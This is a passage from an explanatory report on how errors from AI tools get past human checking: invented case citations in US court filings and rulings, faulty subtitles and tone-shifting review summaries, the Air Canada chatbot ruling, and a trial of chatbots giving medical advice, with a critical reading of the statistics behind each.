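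Software can also suggest possible omissions and let a clinician decide which ones matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested this on 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, with ten suggestions for each. At least one of two clinicians judged 56% of the suggestions to be meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28%. For 24 of the 25 summaries, the suggestions included at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. Reading ten suggestions may be worthwhile for a long hospital stay, but for a 50-word reply to a patient, it could take longer than writing the reply.

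## Invented citations in court filings and rulings

A court filing gets more scrutiny than an AI-drafted reply to a patient, which only the approving doctor checks before the patient reads it. The lawyer who signs the filing is supposed to check it, the opposing side has good reason to look for mistakes, the judge reads both sides' arguments, and an appeal court may go through them again. All of them can check the source, because a legal citation gives the location of a published decision. Even so, a California court cited a nonexistent case in an order, "Marriage of Twigg (1984) 34 Cal.3d 926". The citation refers to page 926 of volume 34 of a series of California Supreme Court reports.

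Invented citations became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim brought in New York against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents.

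### From an online article to a court order

The Twigg citation appeared in a dispute over a dog. *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, traces the citation from one reader to the next.

A divorced man named Torres wanted shared custody of the dog. His ex-wife, Munoz, had read an article on Reddit that described Twigg, a nonexistent case, as a landmark decision on custody. Her cousin Bonar, a lawyer who represented her for free, cited Twigg and another nonexistent case in a letter refusing Torres's request. Torres's lawyer did not notice that the cases were fake. The court ruled against Torres and told his lawyer to draft the formal order, a common practice in some courts. The lawyer included both cases, although they supported the other side, and the court approved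 the order.

Torres appealed, and Bonar cited the cases again. Torres's lawyer then pointed out for the first time that they did not exist. Bonar called the accusation baseless and supplied a false decision date and two more false references for Twigg. She eventually admitted that the case did not exist. She said she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the court's official record.

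In March 2026 the appeal court upheld the order against Torres despite the invented citations, because his lawyer had submitted the text containing them and had not objected in the lower court.

### Orders drafted by one side's lawyer

In Georgia, a similar practice contributed to invented cases in several rulings. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the state's Court of Appeals considered a divorce that a court had granted after informing the wife only through a public notice (Watkins, 2025). She asked the trial court to reopen the case, and it refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent decisions. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both in an earlier filing and appeared to have drafted the order, so the judge had two opportunities to notice them.

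The wife pointed out the invented cases in her appeal. Lynch's response did not address this and contained 15 citations, 11 of them invented or irrelevant to the argument. Lynch cited one invented case to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees.

The wife had no transcript of the trial court hearing. This would normally have weakened her appeal, because Georgia's appeals courts presume that a trial judge followed the law unless the record shows otherwise. The two invented cases in the order were enough to overcome that presumption. The Court of Appeals cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed. It did not determine who or what had put the cases in the order, and said it could only speculate that AI had written Lynch's brief.

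In a later Georgia case, Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder and was serving life in prison plus 13 years, asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI to draft the arguments against her request and a proposed order rejecting it, and did not check the citations. The trial judge issued an order largely based on that draft. Writing for the Georgia Supreme Court in *Payne v. State*, Land (2026) reports that the justices found nine citations in the order to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The prosecutor then admitted to 12 more bad citations in her earlier briefs. The Supreme Court cancelled the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had written.

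In June 2026 the Court of Appeals cancelled part of another ruling, this time in a discrimination case. According to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*, the employees' lawyer had drafted the order, and the judge had signed it with at least one invented case in it.

A judge who receives a proposed order has usually already decided who should win. The judge may therefore check that the order reaches the right result without checking that the cases it cites exist.

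### Errors from judges' own staff

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. Lawyers for the defendants found the errors in both rulings.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey ruled on June 30 in a securities case against CorMedix. On July 22 the defendants' lawyers wrote to him with a list of errors, which Grassley (2025), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, repeated in a letter asking for an explanation. The ruling attributed two statements to the defendants that did not appear in the cited sources, and attributed quotations to court decisions that did not contain them. It also reported that judges had refused to dismiss some earlier cases when they had dismissed them.

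Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. Drafts in his office normally went through several levels of review, but someone had published this one by mistake before it was reviewed. Neals removed the ruling from public view so that nobody would cite it in future cases.

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order on July 20 that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the law and referred to statements from four individuals who appeared nowhere in the case, as Grassley (2025) wrote in a letter to Wingate. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had drafted the order with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that it was issued before it was reviewed. He replaced it on July 23, after the defendants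 asked for a clarification.

The replacement still cited a nonexistent appeal court decision. Wingate also incorporated it into a longer-lasting injunction in August. In his October letter, he explained the errors in the first order but did not mention the invented case in the second. The error came up at the hearing of the state's appeal, according to the appeal court's opinion as quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026).

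In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Mississippi, cancelled the injunction and gave the case to another judge. Wingate had maintained that the original errors were "clerical" and did not affect his legal reasoning. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the appeal judges disagreed and wrote that an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings. They also found serious faults in his reading of the law, so the invented citation was only part of the reason for their decision.

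### Why an easy check does not happen

Looking up a case in a legal database takes little time. In a New York case, a lawyer claimed to have checked her citations by hand, but the judge wrote that any such check would have "instantly shown" that they were wrong. He fined her $2,500, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026).

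But the reader has to decide to check the citation. Language models easily imitate the standard citation format, and no lawyer knows every past case, so an unfamiliar case name doesn't raise suspicion. Damien Charlotin, the researcher who runs the database, made both points and also mentioned time pressure in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

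Readers may also assume that someone else has already checked. Bonar relied on the court's record, although nobody at the court had verified it. If four people each independently missed half of all invented cases, only one case in 16 would get past all of them. But if each relies on the one before, four readers may provide little more protection than one.

Some lawyers rely on more AI instead of checking citations themselves. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The judge found that 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. The Straits Times reports a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer treated these as isolated errors, asked the chatbot Claude to correct them,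 and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations.

Many people who file invented citations are not lawyers. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or how to look up a case. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking citations against court records.

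### Real cases that say something else

A reader who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist. If the case is real but the filing describes it wrongly, finding the case can make the citation seem more reliable.

| Error | Example | What a reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Marriage of Twigg | Look up the citation |
| False quotation from a real case | Quotations in the CorMedix ruling | Search the decision for the words |
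| Wrong outcome | Dismissed cases that the CorMedix ruling reported as continuing | Read how the decision ended |
| Irrelevant real case | Some of the citations in Lynch's brief | Read the decision and compare it with the argument |

The last two checks take more time and often require legal training. Opposing lawyers are well placed to do them, because they know the subject and benefit from finding a mistake. Someone without a lawyer may have nobody to do them.

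Courts also classify these errors differently, so their counts may not be comparable. The New York judge who imposed the $2,500 fine counted a citation as fabricated only if the case could not be found by name, or if it was not at the stated location and had nothing to do with the point. He excluded real cases whose rulings the lawyer had completely misrepresented, though he called such citations "grossly misleading". The Georgia court's 11 bad citations in *Shahid* included real but irrelevant cases.

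### What the database can measure

Charlotin started his database in April 2025. By November 23, 2026, it contained 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from decisions. He normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so an accusation by the other side is not enough. He makes some exceptions for judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

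An error rate would require two numbers:

error rate = filings with AI-invented material / all filings prepared with AI

The database provides only part of the first number and nothing for the second. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the count is too low: many invented citations go unnoticed, judges do not always mention the ones they notice, and most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that the federal courts do not systematically track such incidents nationally, so they cannot supply the missing figures.

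The number of entries in the database also depends on how well people check filings. Suppose 1,000 filings contain invented cases and courts identify 20% of them, which gives 200 entries. If the number of faulty filings falls to 500 but courts identify 60%, there will be 300 entries, a 50% increase even though half as many filings were faulty.

The total can also depend on which cases a tracker includes. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK by October 2026, while Charlotin's database had 59 from Britain in June. Some of the difference may come from the four months between the counts, and some from Lee's inclusion of suspected cases.

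Researchers can avoid these problems by checking a whole collection of documents, including those nobody has complained about. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained at least 146,932 invented references. For courts, researchers could take a random sample of filings and look up every citation.

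The database is not a sound basis for ranking research tools by reliability either. Its entries most often involve general chatbots, particularly ChatGPT, and specialised legal tools seem more reliable in Charlotin's data, though they also invent material. But ChatGPT may appear often simply because many people use it, and lawyers who pay for a specialised tool may check its output more carefully.

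Direct tests of error rates become outdated quickly. The Georgia court in *Shahid* cited a Stanford test in which older general models, including ChatGPT 3.5, gave false answers at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's main ruling. The court noted that the share of bad citations in Lynch's brief, 73%, was consistent with the use of such a model. This is weak evidence, because answering a question about a known case is a different task from finding cases to cite, and the court was examining this brief because its citations were bad. The 75% figure is also a poor guide to current software. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a test of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, in which the newer ones almost never invented academic sources. The test did not cover court decisions.

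### Penalties and new procedures

Most courts have responded by enforcing existing rules. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules for civil cases, anyone who signs a filing vouches for its legal basis, and a judge can penalise them if it has none. Fines are often small, such as the $1,000 in Louisiana, where the lawyer also had to take a three-hour course. An Oregon court set fines of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. For one brief with at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations, the total was $16,500, which the court reduced to $10,000, according to Law & Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI*. The opposing lawyers had told the brief's author about the errors seven months before the court questioned him, but he had done nothing.

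Other penalties are much heavier. The Georgia Supreme Court barred the prosecutor in *Payne* from appearing before it for six months. In the trademark case, the lawyer kept filing false citations after a warning, and the judge ruled against his client without deciding the dispute on its merits. In October 2026 she also ordered the lawyer to personally pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The client lost the case because of a failure to review the filings, which the client was in no position to correct.

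If people had to disclose AI use, readers could know which documents need closer checking. Under interim guidance for the federal courts, issued in July 2025, judges and staff should verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose its use. Neither Neals nor Wingate had a rule on AI use by the people who file documents in their courts. Disclosure also depends on the honesty of the person who used the AI, and the intern in Neals's office told nobody. In *Payne*, the Georgia Supreme Court urged trial judges to read every proposed order on the understanding that AI may have written it, which doesn't rely on disclosure.

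After the withdrawn rulings, Neals put his office's existing ban on generative AI in writing. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review each draft independently, and his staff must print every cited case and attach it. Printing should expose an invented case even if every reader assumes it exists, because staff won't find it in a legal database, but someone has to read the printout to catch a real case that the draft misdescribes.

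Invented citations may be becoming less common. Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, although the Fifth Circuit (2026) had written in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating". By November 23 he had recorded only 117 for the fourth quarter. The latest figures will probably rise as people report older decisions. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November, but the quarterly counts imply that only about 700 were decided in that period, so the rest were probably older.

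Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models. Penalties may also have helped, but they became more common as the software improved, so the totals don't show how much each contributed. A published warning is not always enough. The Georgia Court of Appeals decided *Shahid* on June 30, 2025, and less than 11 weeks later a trial judge in the same state issued the order in *Payne*.

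## Subtitles and review summaries that change a reader's judgement

In experiments, errors in automatic subtitles have changed viewers' opinions of the speaker, and errors in review summaries have changed readers' opinions of the product. These viewers and readers have no duty to check the text, unlike lawyers and judges, who are supposed to check the citations they use but sometimes don't.

### The same talk with accurate and faulty subtitles

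In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) tested whether bad subtitles lower viewers' opinion of the speaker. They took one-minute clips from four little-watched TED talks by entrepreneurs in India, all men of South Asian appearance. They used voice software to make two versions of each clip, one with an American accent and one with an Indian accent, both timed to match the original. Each man appeared with both accents, so differences in looks or gestures could not affect the comparison.

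One of the researchers wrote the accurate subtitles by hand. For the faulty ones, the team ran the clips through seven services, including Zoom, YouTube and Whisper, and chose the worst, Google Meet, which had an average word error rate of 31%. For each clip, they compared Google Meet's transcripts of the two accents and used the one with more errors as the subtitles for both.

Each of the 207 participants, all in the United States, watched two clips with the same accent, one with accurate subtitles and one with faulty ones. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the speaker pronounced words clearly, that the speaker seemed knowledgeable, that the talk's main points were clear, and that its message felt genuine.

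| Average rating | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Content, American accent | 4.26 | 3.80 |
| Content, Indian accent | 4.21 | 3.87 |

Faulty subtitles lowered the speaker's rating by about 0.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.61. Participants had the sound on, and the researchers excluded people who failed questions about what they had heard. The voice was equally clear with either set of subtitles, but when the subtitles were faulty, viewers rated its pronunciation as less clear and thought the speaker knew less about the subject.

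One explanation is that viewers blamed the speaker for the software's mistakes, but Kadoma and colleagues did not test this. Subtitles that contradict the sound also make a talk harder to follow, which may lead viewers to rate everything about it lower without considering who caused the errors. Participants also rated the subtitles after each clip, so they may have paid more attention to the second set than an ordinary viewer would.

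An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) found that subtitle errors did not affect opinions of the speaker or the content. Kadoma and colleagues suggest they could detect an effect because they kept the speaker's appearance and delivery the same. This is plausible, but the two results conflict, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The effect also probably depends on how bad the subtitles are. The recognisers that Mansoor and colleagues tested on clear speech had less than half the 31% error rate of the subtitles in this experiment. Kadoma and colleagues argue that 31% is realistic, because their clips had clear sound and many real recordings do not. But they compared only two levels of quality, so their results cannot show whether subtitles with a 10% error rate would do a third as much damage or none at all.

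### Speakers whom software recognises less well

The experiment found no sign that viewers penalised one accent more than the other, but this is weak evidence that they treated the two equally. The confidence interval for the difference between the two penalties runs from −0.24 to 0.24 points, so one accent could have been penalised noticeably more without the researchers detecting it. The American voice also may not have sounded fully American, because the software laid it over speech by someone with an Indian accent. In a preliminary test, the difference between the accents was statistically significant but small.

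Even if bad subtitles do the same harm to every speaker, some groups will be harmed more because they get bad subtitles more often. The experiment removed this inequality by showing the same faulty text with both accents. In 2020, a team led by Allison Koenecke found that commercial recognisers made more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers, even when they said identical phrases.

More recent studies still find that speech recognition is less accurate for some speakers than for others. Kadoma and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which software that transcribes recorded job interviews made more errors for applicants with non-standard accents. They also cite studies that found similar gaps for regional dialects in other languages. Speech impairments can produce much larger differences, as Alsayegh and Masood found when comparing speakers with mild and severe dysarthria.

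A simple calculation shows how these differences could add up:

average loss = share of talks with faulty subtitles × loss per faulty talk

Suppose 10% of one group's talks and 40% of another's have subtitles as bad as those in the experiment. At 0.45 points per faulty talk, the first group loses an average of 0.045 points per talk and the second loses 0.18, four times as much, even if viewers have no prejudice about accents. Any prejudice would add to this, and earlier research has found that listeners often consider speakers with non-standard accents less credible, with or without subtitles.

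This could matter in job interviews. Some employers ask applicants to record answers to set questions, and a manager later watches the videos with automatic subtitles. A manager who finds one applicant hard to follow may not realise that the subtitles are part of the reason. The effect on hiring is unknown, because the participants in the experiment made no decisions about the speakers.

Errors can also affect the speakers. Kadoma and colleagues cite a study in which Black speakers became more self-conscious than white speakers when a recogniser misunderstood them. In another, non-native English speakers who presented at academic conferences worried that using automatic subtitles would make them look less competent.

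### Changes of emphasis in summaries

Viewers can often spot a wrong subtitle because it doesn't match the sound. Readers are less likely to notice when a summary changes the balance of a text, because every sentence in the summary may be true.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a summarised review of a Samsung tablet. The reviewer called the tablet fun and useful for the price, praised its apps, speed and light weight, and still enjoyed it most of the time, but was returning it because it had too little storage, drained its battery and sometimes lost its connection. The summary by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, briefly mentioned the apps and customisation, then listed the faults and the return. It left out the price, speed and light weight. Every statement in the summary has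 a basis in the review, but the overall tone changed from neutral to negative, according to the paper's method.

As with omissions in medical notes, a reader would need the original to know what is missing. But it is also hard to say when a change of emphasis is an error. In this example, the reviewer did return the tablet, so someone deciding whether to buy one might find the negative summary fair.

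The final version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such changes occur. Six language models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 26.4% of cases.

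UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, gives a figure of 26.5% for reviews alone, but the 26.4% is an average across reviews and interviews. The results for individual models work out to about 22% for reviews and 30% for interviews.

The changes also went in both directions. The earlier version of the paper gives a breakdown for four of the models on product reviews:

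| Model | Any change of label | Changed to positive | Changed from positive to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 3.8% | 21.2% |

For all four models, the most common change in sentiment was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of summaries made a neutral or negative review look positive.

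Some of the recorded changes are probably labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's ratings matched the reviewers' own star ratings, grouped into three classes, 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even if no summary changed the tone. The real figure is probably smaller, because an ambiguous review tends to have an ambiguous summary that gets the same wrong label. Even so, the rates for the first three models in the table are too close to 15% to be reliable measures of how often summaries change the tone.

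A peer reviewer pointed out that human summarisers also choose what to emphasise, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not say whether the models were better or worse than people. They argued that the comparison matters less in practice, because companies use AI to write more summaries than people could.

When the researchers told Llama-3-8B to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment, its rate on product reviews rose slightly, from 14.5% to 15.2%. The best method they highlight for this model lowered the rate only to 13.6%.

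### The buying experiment

Alessa and colleagues tested whether a change of tone affects decisions by showing 70 people reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants read either the original reviews, which were neutral or negative, or AI summaries that wrongly made the reviews sound positive. They chose the product 83.7% of the time after reading the summaries and 52.3% of the time after reading the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

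The paper's abstract and the university's announcement both describe this as people being "32% more likely" to buy. The rounded figures, 84% and 52%, differ by 32 percentage points, which is not the same thing. An increase of 32% over 52.3% would give only 69%. The actual relative increase is:

83.7 / 52.3 ≈ 1.60

So participants were about 60% more likely to choose the product after reading a summary.

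Choosing a product in a survey also differs from buying it, since nobody spent any money. Participants were willing to pay only 4.5% more after reading a summary, which suggests a much weaker effect than the change in choices does. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that participants chose between two manufacturers of each product, which may explain the difference. With two options, 52% is close to an even split, and a slight preference could decide the choice.

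The summaries differed from the reviews in length as well as tone. A short text with few details might make a product more appealing even if it kept the original tone. A group that read accurate summaries would have helped separate the effects of length and tone.

The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, so the result does not describe the effect of a typical summary. If 4% of summaries make a review look positive, and each raises the share of people who choose the product by 31 percentage points, the average increase across all summaries is about 1.2 points. Summaries that make good reviews look worse could cancel out some or all of that increase. But the effect could be large for the seller of a particular product, because many customers may read the same misleading summary.

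### Summaries of many reviews

Shopping and travel sites usually summarise many reviews at once. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels in US cities with 96,630 customer reviews, using a program that scored the tone of each text from −1 to 1. The summaries were more positive, averaging 0.94 compared with 0.71 for the reviews, and the gap was largest for hotels with low ratings and few reviews.

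This seems to conflict with the results for single reviews, where the most common change was from positive to neutral, but summarising about a hundred opinions is a different task. If most guests liked a hotel, a summary that reports the majority view can score close to 1, while a few angry reviews lower the average score of the individual reviews. Part of the gap may come from comparing one text with an average of many. The pattern for low-rated hotels is also partly inevitable, because the reviews of a very good hotel are already so positive that a summary can't be much more so.

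A summary that reflects the majority can omit what a customer most needs to know. If 90 guests liked the breakfast and 10 found mould in the bathroom, a summary of the most common opinions may leave out the mould.

Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. Fake reviews tend to resemble one another, so a system that summarizes recurring themes is likely to include theirs. The summary could then accurately reflect the reviews as a whole and still mislead the customer.

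### Reading the reviews as well

Customers can usually scroll down and read the original reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much reading them helps. They asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other.

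The researchers edited real Amazon summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each. For example, the camera's autofocus was fast in the positive summary and slow in the negative one. The reviews could also be positive or negative, so they agreed with the summary for some products and conflicted with it for others.

People's opinions moved towards the summary. On a five-point scale, the researchers' statistical model implies an average shift of about 0.9 points when people read the summary before the reviews, and about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. This may be partly because the seller's description had already given people a good opinion of the product, leaving more room for their ratings to fall than to rise.

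When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews. Reading the reviews can therefore correct much of the effect of a misleading summary. But Wang and colleagues cite research on web searches in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links that followed. A summary has the most influence when a site puts it first, and that position may also discourage people from checking it.

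Participants generally considered the reviews more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced their ratings more. A company that asked customers whether they relied on its summaries could therefore underestimate the summaries' influence.

Subtitle errors lowered viewers' ratings in the experiment by Kadoma and colleagues, even though the viewers could hear every word the speaker said. The most direct remedy is to correct the subtitles before anyone sees them. A speaker can do this for a recording, but not during a live call, because the subtitles appear on other people's screens as the speaker talks.

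## Members of the public asking chatbots for advice

People who ask a chatbot for advice are often the only ones to see the answer before they act on it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family, and Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about them. According to the chatbot's reply, customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada did not accept applications after the trip.

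Moffatt booked the flight at full price, booked a return flight a few days later, and applied for a partial refund on November 17. In February 2023, after a long email exchange, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its reply linked to a page with the correct policy. The two sides could not agree, and Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

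### Why the tribunal held the airline responsible

The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) under the law of negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer can show that a business owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them misleading information, and that they lost money because they reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

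Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust the policy page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no duty to check the chatbot's answer, unlike a lawyer who signs a court filing.

On the day of the first booking, Moffatt spoke to an employee by phone about the size of the discount. There is no evidence that either of them mentioned applying for it after the trip. The employee could have corrected the chatbot's mistake, but Moffatt had no reason to ask about it.

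The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The ticket prices in the decision imply damages of $670.88, but two of its totals are each off by $10.)

Air Canada did not submit the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms could protect a company. The airline also did not explain how its chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether a language model invented the policy or the chatbot gave a wrong prewritten answer. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the reply, but a customer without one might struggle to prove what a chatbot had written.

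### Medical advice with and without a chatbot

Wrong health advice can do more harm than advice that leads someone to buy an expensive ticket, because a refund can't make up for staying at home during a medical emergency. About one in six adults use chatbots for health information at least once a month, according to surveys cited in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*.

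The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial of how well chatbots help people make medical decisions. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave participants detailed medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to work out what the condition might be and what to do next, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly Google.

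Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the main results of a trial with 1,298 participants in Britain and ten scenarios. The trial tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R, which are now old models. The researchers also tested the models without participants by entering the full scenarios themselves.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
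|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people who used chatbots did no better than the control group on either task. The models could name the condition almost every time, but they did not help people to name it. This result doesn't show that asking a chatbot is more dangerous than searching the web, although the university's announcement warns of danger.

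The two columns show different problems. For identifying the condition, people scored at least 60 percentage points lower than the models alone, so most of the models' accuracy was lost in the conversation. For the next step, the gap was only about 12 points, because the models alone were right in only about 56% of cases. Even if people had given the models every detail and followed the advice exactly, they would still have chosen correctly only that often. The next step matters more for safety, since someone who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor.

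### Where the conversations went wrong

Bean and colleagues examined about 30 of the conversations in detail. CNA reports that about half the mistakes seemed to come from users entering too little information or leaving out the most relevant symptoms. One participant asked about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but did not describe their location or frequency. The model suggested indigestion, although the missing details would probably have pointed to gallstones.

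In this case, the chatbot was never told where it hurt. A doctor would have asked, and Bean argues that chatbots should too, because patients can't be expected to know which symptoms matter. An AI scribe, by contrast, can omit something the patient did say.

Other mistakes came from the models. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised going to hospital. The other described a "terrible" headache and was told to lie down in a darkened room. The second participant had mentioned all the main symptoms, so this error is hard to blame on the user. In another conversation, a model gave an emergency phone number with too few digits to be real.

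Participants also had trouble using the replies, which often mixed good and bad advice. A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply can use medical training to tell the good advice from the bad, but most participants had no such training. The person told to rest in a dark room had no easy way to see that this advice, which was plausible for a migraine, was wrong.

### Whether the results still apply

Participants worked from written scenarios, and people with real symptoms may behave differently. Someone with stomach pain knows where it hurts and may mention it without being asked. But they may also be frightened, or unsure which symptoms are new, whereas the scenarios listed the relevant facts.

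The trial's models are a bigger limitation. OpenAI told The New York Times that it had phased out its model used in the trial and that current ones were much better at health questions. According to OpenAI's own data, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

More medical knowledge alone could not have closed much of the gap in identifying conditions, because the old models already got 94.9% right when they had the full scenario. Follow-up questions could close more of it by drawing out the missing information. Better judgement by the models could make a large difference in deciding what to do next. Newer chatbots may therefore help people more than these did, but higher scores on medical exam questions would not show that they do. Bean's team plans to repeat the study over time and in other countries and languages.

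### Who checks a chatbot's answer

Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer with one click, and people with a medical question can search the web. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied how often people check when checking is this easy. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer that included links to sources. Participants could send the chatbot more messages, click a button for Google results, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

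The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, gave each participant three correct answers and three wrong ones. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Some participants saw the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins, and others saw Asian elephants.

Yazan and colleagues report that 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but this includes people who only sent another message to the chatbot whose answer they were supposed to be checking. By a stricter measure, which counts only people who opened a website that was not an AI tool, 136 of the 199 participants (68%) checked at least one answer. Most people opened such a website either for all six questions (82) or for none (63), and the other 54 did so for some.

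People were not measurably more or less likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had given the right and wrong answers a similar structure and made sure that all the links worked, so readers could not tell from the page which answers needed checking.

Trust was the best predictor of whether people checked a chatbot's answers. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other websites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so some may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found errors. The study therefore cannot establish that low trust caused the checking. People were also somewhat more likely to open a website if they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot.

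Participants who knew more about AI did not check more often, but they got better results when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they read.

### Whether checking helped

Participants who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate than those who opened fewer. This result probably understates how useful web searches are, because the researchers had looked for questions on which online sources conflict and took the wrong answer options from common misleading search results. Someone who searches for Air Canada's bereavement policy has an easier task, because the airline's own page states it.

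People who tended to consult a second AI tool were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as an alternative way of checking. But they also found that the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used other AI tools more than they usually did. The people who consulted a second tool may have been more careful or otherwise better at the task.

The participants may also have checked more than most people do. Many people invited dropped out when they learned they had to install the tracking extension, and those who stayed knew the researchers could see which pages they opened.

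### A warm tone

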